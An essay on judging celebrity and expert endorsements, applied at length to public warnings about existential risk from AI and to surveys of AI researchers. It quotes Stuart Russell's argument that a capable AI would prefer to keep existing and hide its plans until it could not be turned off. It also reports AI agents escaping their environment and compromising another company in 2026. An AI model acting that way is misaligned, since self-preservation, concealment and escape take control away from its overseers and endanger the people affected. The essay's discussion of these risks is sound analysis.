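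Scientists can also use their reputations beyond their expertise. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) describes people who are competent in one field but pass judgment on questions in another where they lack competence. One example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who promoted large doses of vitamin C. Ballantyne recounts, in a passage quoted in the online essay *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, that researchers tested the therapies and found that they did not have the promised effects. Pauling then accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne thinks trespassers lack either the relevant evidence or the skill to interpret it.

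Someone like Pauling can mislead people more than an actor can. He was a scientist and talked like one, and a listener who knew about his Nobel Prize might well have given him the specialist's 70%.

People can also become famous in their own field for qualities that make them less reliable. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts with the most media exposure tended to be less accurate than their less prominent colleagues. He argued that the media like confident people with one big idea and a simple story, and that such people make poor forecasters. Viewers can judge confidence immediately, but they may have to wait years to see a forecast fail, and few remember it by then.

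Medicine on television has a similar problem. Researchers led by Korownyk (2014) checked the advice on two popular American programs, *The Dr. Oz Show* and *The Doctors*. As Relias Media's *Popular TV Medical Advice Shows Not as Accurate as Your Patients Think* describes, they picked 40 episodes of each from early 2013 at random, listed every recommendation, and had experienced reviewers search for evidence on 80 from each program. The reviewers found at least a case study, which may describe a single patient, in support of 54% of the 160 recommendations, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 62%. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *TV Medical Shows* gives the figures for each program:

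| What the reviewers found | *The Dr. Oz Show* | *The Doctors* |
|---|---|---|
| At least a case study in support | 46% | 63% |
| Evidence against the recommendation | 15% | 14% |
| No evidence | 39% | 24% |
| Believable or somewhat believable evidence in support | 33% | 53% |

The programs disclosed possible conflicts of interest for 0.4% of recommendations. A viewer who assumed that believable evidence supported a recommendation on *The Dr. Oz Show* would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time. These figures don't show that fame made the advice worse, because the study didn't compare the programs with ordinary doctors, who also recommend things on weak evidence.

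### Outsiders and go-betweens

Some people think the complaint about trespassing mostly protects insiders. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, describes Ballantyne's paper as basically a long argument that people should stay in their lane, and raises the question of who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The question is fair because the people with the best claim to draw a field's boundaries are usually already in the field and may have a reputation or an income to protect.

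Independence is also a reason to give outsiders' opinions some weight. Specialists in one field often share training, data and sources of money. If they also share a blind spot, agreement among a hundred of them may be little better evidence than the opinion of one, as with the ten celebrities who had a single briefing. An outsider could then add more than another specialist would, even if the outsider is somewhat less reliable, but only if the outsider has really examined the evidence separately.

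Watson (2022) reads Ballantyne as holding that trespassing is usually, but not always, a bad way to form beliefs. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers have recognized, by pointing to relevant skills and evidence. But they add that a justified trespasser must also have a good sense of how and to whom to defer. By deference they mean taking other people's opinions and the shape of the existing debate very seriously, which is less than doing as one is told. Pauling was highly skilled but seems to have failed on deference, since he responded to contrary studies by accusing the researchers.

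A celebrity who knows nothing about a subject can still help by sending people to someone who does. When a reporter asked Jürgen Klopp, then manager of Liverpool, about COVID-19 in 2020, he replied, "It's not important what famous people say." Archer, Alfano and Dennis, in *On the Uses and Abuses of Celebrity Epistemic Power*, sympathize with this but think celebrities can do better than decline to answer. They argue that people who get more attention on a subject than they deserve have a general duty to direct it to those who deserve it, though not at every opportunity. In a pandemic, where following expert advice can prevent serious harm, the duty may become strict.

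Archer and colleagues cite an analysis of 225 false or misleading claims about COVID-19 from early 2020. Politicians, celebrities and other public figures produced or spread only 20% of the claims, but those claims drew 69% of the engagement on social media.

Celebrities can also help by example, without asking anyone to believe them. Elvis Presley was vaccinated against polio on television in 1956, and some writers credit this with encouraging teenagers to get vaccinated. Archer and colleagues compare celebrities in this role to fitness instructors, who need to know the movements but not the physiology behind them, though the comparison works only if someone competent has chosen the movements.

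Archer and Cawston make a related case in *Celebrity Politics and Democratic Elitism* (2022). Democratic elitism is the view that democracy consists mainly of voters choosing between competing leaders, who then govern. Archer and Cawston argue that celebrities' power over what people believe can be a valuable resource for such a democracy, although it brings risks to which elite theories are especially vulnerable.

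Celebrities can be poor go-betweens because choosing the right expert also takes some knowledge. Archer and colleagues criticize Oprah Winfrey for promoting Phil McGraw, the television host known as Dr. Phil, who called for an end to lockdowns despite having no expertise in epidemiology. Still, a recommendation of a named expert is easier to check than a bare opinion, because people can look up the expert's work and see what colleagues think of it.

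### Five questions to ask

Readers can roughly estimate the likelihood ratio of a famous person's endorsement by asking five questions. If the answers are bad, they have reason to set the endorsement aside and look at the claim itself.

1. What is the fame for? It counts if it came from work on this question and if people who could spot mistakes judged that work. Sales and viewing figures don't qualify.
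2. What has the person studied? Someone famous for one thing may have spent years on another, so an actor or a chemist can pass here.
3. What do they gain? Ask whether they would have said the same thing if it were false. Money is the obvious reason to do so, but publicity and loyalty to a group can have the same effect. A statement that costs the speaker something is usually better evidence.
4. Whom do they rely on? If they name an expert, go to the expert. If several famous people rely on the same one, count them once.
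5. What do other specialists say? This question would have caught Pauling, who did well on the first two if the reader wasn't strict about which science he was famous for. If the specialists disagree with the celebrity, find out whether they reached their view separately and whether the celebrity has answered their reasons.

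## How warnings about AI by famous people were cited and dismissed

In 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article on the risks of advanced AI, under a headline that began with Stephen Hawking's name. Hawking wrote it with two physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook. His co-authors' names appear only at the foot of the page, and the line under the headline mentions only "a group of leading scientists", so a hurried reader would probably have missed the one AI researcher in the group.

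The four argued that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. They said a machine more intelligent than people might repeatedly improve its own design, and that the long-term question would be whether anyone could control it. Physicists are good judges of the first claim, but self-improvement and control are questions for computer science, so Russell's name should have counted most.

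That December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The same year, according to Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking*, Elon Musk tweeted that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had been reading *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Hawking and Musk were both talking about existential risk from AI, the possibility that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Anyone who wanted to check Musk's claim could read Bostrom's book.

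Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) reports that 12% of the articles about AI in six British news outlets over eight months mentioned Musk. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics. Some of the articles that mentioned Musk may not have discussed his warnings, so the 12% measures his prominence, not how many people believed him.

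In 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilization. John Hickenlooper, the governor of Colorado, said afterwards that many of the governors felt as if they were with Alexander Graham Bell or Thomas Edison. Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk* quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, who complained that Musk's "megaphone" was distorting the debate. Kambhampati thought the takeover scenarios were far-fetched, though he did not object to a few people studying them. He denied that running companies that use machine learning qualified Musk to judge such scenarios.

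### Four dismissals

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, answered a question about Hawking and Musk at a conference in Stockholm by saying that both were brilliant but neither was a computer scientist. This was true, and it was a fair reason not to take their word for it, but it didn't show that AI was safe. Schmidt also argued that people would notice if computers tried to destroy them and would start turning the machines off. The AI would then have to flee from one computer to another, a scenario he called "a movie."

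Russell had already given a reason to doubt this. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute devoted to AI risk, quoted it in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* in December 2014. Russell wrote that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence because it must exist to succeed at its task. Such a system would have a reason to hide its plans until nobody could turn it off. Schmidt may have had a good reply, but he couldn't have dismissed Russell by saying "he's not a computer scientist", because Russell is one.

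Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a better argument in an essay on AI policy that The Irish Times (2017) quoted. Calo wrote that nothing in the literature suggested AI could fully model the intelligence of even a lower mammal. Calo thought this explained why claims of a "pending AI apocalypse" came "almost exclusively" from people with no formal training in the field, such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. A law professor is open to the same complaint, but the argument still deserves an answer, because if nearly all the people best placed to see a danger deny it, that is evidence against the danger. Calo's argument therefore depends on what AI researchers thought.

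In Mind Matters' *Advice to Physicists*, Robert Marks, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, accuses Hawking of celebrity overreach. He begins with the actor Kevin Costner's testimony to Congress about oil spills, then turns to Hawking, whom he considers a genius in cosmology but out of his depth on AI. Marks objects that Hawking assumed AI could be creative and overlooked the work of Roger Penrose, who argued that creativity can't be reduced to computation. But Penrose is a mathematical physicist who made his name partly by working with Hawking on black holes, so Marks can't consistently dismiss Hawking's views on AI because of his background while relying on Penrose.

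It's also doubtful that AI would need to be creative in Marks's sense to be dangerous. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in July 2026 AI agents made by OpenAI escaped their intended environment and compromised another AI company, Hugging Face, and that OpenAI then paused parts of its development work.

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) was more interested in the influence of the warnings than in whether they were true. Galanos traced statements by "prestigious commentators" through the press and into policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US between 2014 and 2018. Galanos calls these commentators "expanding experts", people whose expertise in other fields is undeniable but whose knowledge of AI is questionable. This is close to what Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. Galanos found few AI experts in these debates and recommended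 that governments bring them into policymaking. That recommendation seems right however dangerous AI is.

Galanos's later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, describes Hawking and Musk as having little or no knowledge of AI programming. That is a reasonable complaint, but judging these warnings takes more than knowledge of programming. Muehlhauser pointed out that people who build AI systems are not experts in long-term forecasting, and that their record of predicting progress in AI was mixed at best.

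### What AI researchers thought

Calo's claim about who was worried was already doubtful when he made it. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* had listed specialists who took the problem seriously, among them David McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue. The list came from a search for people who agreed, so it could show that such researchers existed but not how common they were.

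Oren Etzioni, a prominent AI researcher, tried to find out in 2016 by asking fellows of the same association that Kambhampati later led when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results. Eighty people answered, or 41% of those he asked:

| When superintelligence will arrive | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
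| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni's article appeared in *MIT Technology Review* with a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. In retelling the story, BioEdge contrasted "celebrities" who had endorsed Bostrom's book, such as Musk and Bill Gates, with the experts who disagreed with it.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would come, not whether AI was a threat, and had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. They noted that the same figures could have supported the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

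Bostrom, however, had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the threat in a survey. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or worse. Muehlhauser, apparently using the same survey, reported that they gave an average probability of 8% to existential catastrophe and 40% to "on balance good". The figures are compatible because the 15% includes outcomes that are bad but not catastrophic. So leading researchers did not expect a catastrophe, but many thought one possible.

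Etzioni responded that his article had offered unique data, and apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He did not answer the objection that he had asked the wrong question.

More recent surveys have the same problem with wording. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares these answers with those of people who attended a Harvard event on the subject. The attendees' median was about 50% before the event began, which illustrates how much the result depends on who is asked.

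A similar bias could have affected the researchers' own figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the same AI association, who was one of about 20,000 people invited to take part but declined because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the estimates are too high, although Grace and colleagues took steps to limit and measure such bias.

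A team at University College London asked an open question instead: "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% of 3,718 answers named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. Karanam fairly concludes that researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but the article's title suggests that they are not concerned about it at all, which doesn't follow. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well be concerned about it and still worry more about fraud.

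The answers to that survey date from 2025 or earlier. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. For the period to 2100, the median expert said 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

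AI researchers still disagree widely about the size of the risk. But many take it seriously, so critics can no longer dismiss it as a concern of only physicists and billionaires.

### Scientists and entertainers on the same list

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by Hawking's former co-author Max Tegmark, released a 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories included Russell and two other AI pioneers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the musician will.i.am also signed.

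News coverage again put the celebrities first. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, quotes Prince Harry before any scientist, and CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* does the same. *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, in the trade publication The Decoder, instead picks out Hinton and Bengio as some of the field's biggest names.

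The statement, which O'Brien quotes in full, calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can keep superintelligence safe and under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Prince Harry doesn't need to know whether superintelligence can be made safe, because he is asking to leave that to scientists. On public support, his opinion counts as much as anyone else's. He does have to judge whether a ban is the right policy while scientists disagree. That depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept, which is not a technical question, and partly on how large the risk is. He presumably relies on people like Hinton and Bengio to judge the size of the risk, so his signature adds almost nothing to theirs on that point.

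O'Brien reports that the organizers included Bannon and another conservative commentator, Glenn Beck, to appeal to President Trump's political movement. Tegmark said the argument had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" but had now gone mainstream. In March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) brought together a similar mix, with Bengio and Bannon alongside Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

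The YouTube creators of Team Human also appeal to specialists. Their statement says that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it, and calls for a global slowdown "alongside a chorus of experts". But they give different reasons for signing. Joseph's Machines cites the escape of AI models in July. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment and is also concerned about critical thinking and creativity, while Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. These may all be good reasons to slow AI down, but only the first has much to do with losing control of it, so the other two endorsements add little evidence of that danger.

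Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* says governments "won't act without seeing how much the public cares", and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers. The creators' fame is useful for this because they can ask a great many people to sign. Their 300 million subscribers are a poor measure of public concern, though, because subscribing to a channel doesn't mean agreeing with its owner about AI, and many people subscribe to several. A poll is a much better measure. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and 8% think it is developing too slowly.

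Critics think campaigns like these give the public a false picture of expert opinion. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups were recruiting online creators, and wrote that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. A year earlier, the London survey team had made the broader complaint that the "loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out the range of views among researchers (Tech Brew, 2025). They meant company leaders and AI evangelists as well as self-proclaimed experts.

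The *Inquirer*'s objection is a good one against a creator who tells viewers that extinction is imminent. It is weaker against one who says that AI is developing too fast, which many researchers also believe. The groups mostly approached science educators and people who already made videos about AI, so some of these creators probably know more about it than a typical film star does.

### Comparing the speakers

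| Speaker | Source of fame | Relevant knowledge | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking | Cosmology | The physical limits of computation; little about AI systems | Little beyond publicity |
| Musk in 2014 | Electric cars and rockets | Bostrom's book; some contact with the technology | No AI company of his own |
| Musk since 2023 | The same, and AI | Access to his own company's researchers and results | A rival's slowdown could help him |
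| Hinton | Research on neural networks, the basis of modern AI | Deep knowledge of how the systems work; less about forecasting | Little obvious gain; he is warning about his own life's work |
| Team Human creators | Online videos | Varies; they cite experts | Publicity and their audience's approval |

Hinton does best on this comparison. He won his Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, but the prize is in physics, so someone who applied Schmidt's test by looking only at the prize would have put him with Hawking. He could still be wrong about the future. Other specialists in the same technology are less worried, and he has no special training in predicting what societies will do with it.

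Musk's case is harder to judge because his commercial interest in AI grew along with his knowledge of it. In March 2023 he was the most prominent signatory of an open letter asking AI companies to pause the development of more powerful models for six months. O'Brien notes that he was quietly founding his own AI startup at the time. A pause would have given him time to catch up, so he had a reason to ask for one whether or not he believed in the danger. In 2014 he knew less about AI but didn't have that reason.

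### When the heads of AI companies ask for a slowdown

By September 2026 the heads of all four leading AI companies, including Musk, had publicly called for a slowdown. They clearly knew about AI, so the obvious objection is that they may be seeking regulation that favours their own companies.

The suspicion is reasonable. Large companies can afford tests and paperwork that would ruin a small competitor, and a firm that calls its product dangerous also implies that the product is powerful. But a company that sincerely feared AI would probably ask for regulation too. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, explain that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. A chief executive's request for regulation is therefore weak evidence of either sincerity or cynicism. Academics such as Russell, who have no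 AI company to protect, are better witnesses on this point.

The Trump administration's answer did not depend on anyone's motives. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Axios quotes it as saying. That may be wrong, since the companies' employees were asking for an international effort for exactly this reason. But it is an objection to the slowdown itself, so its merit does not depend on whether an AI company employee or Prince Harry is asking for one.
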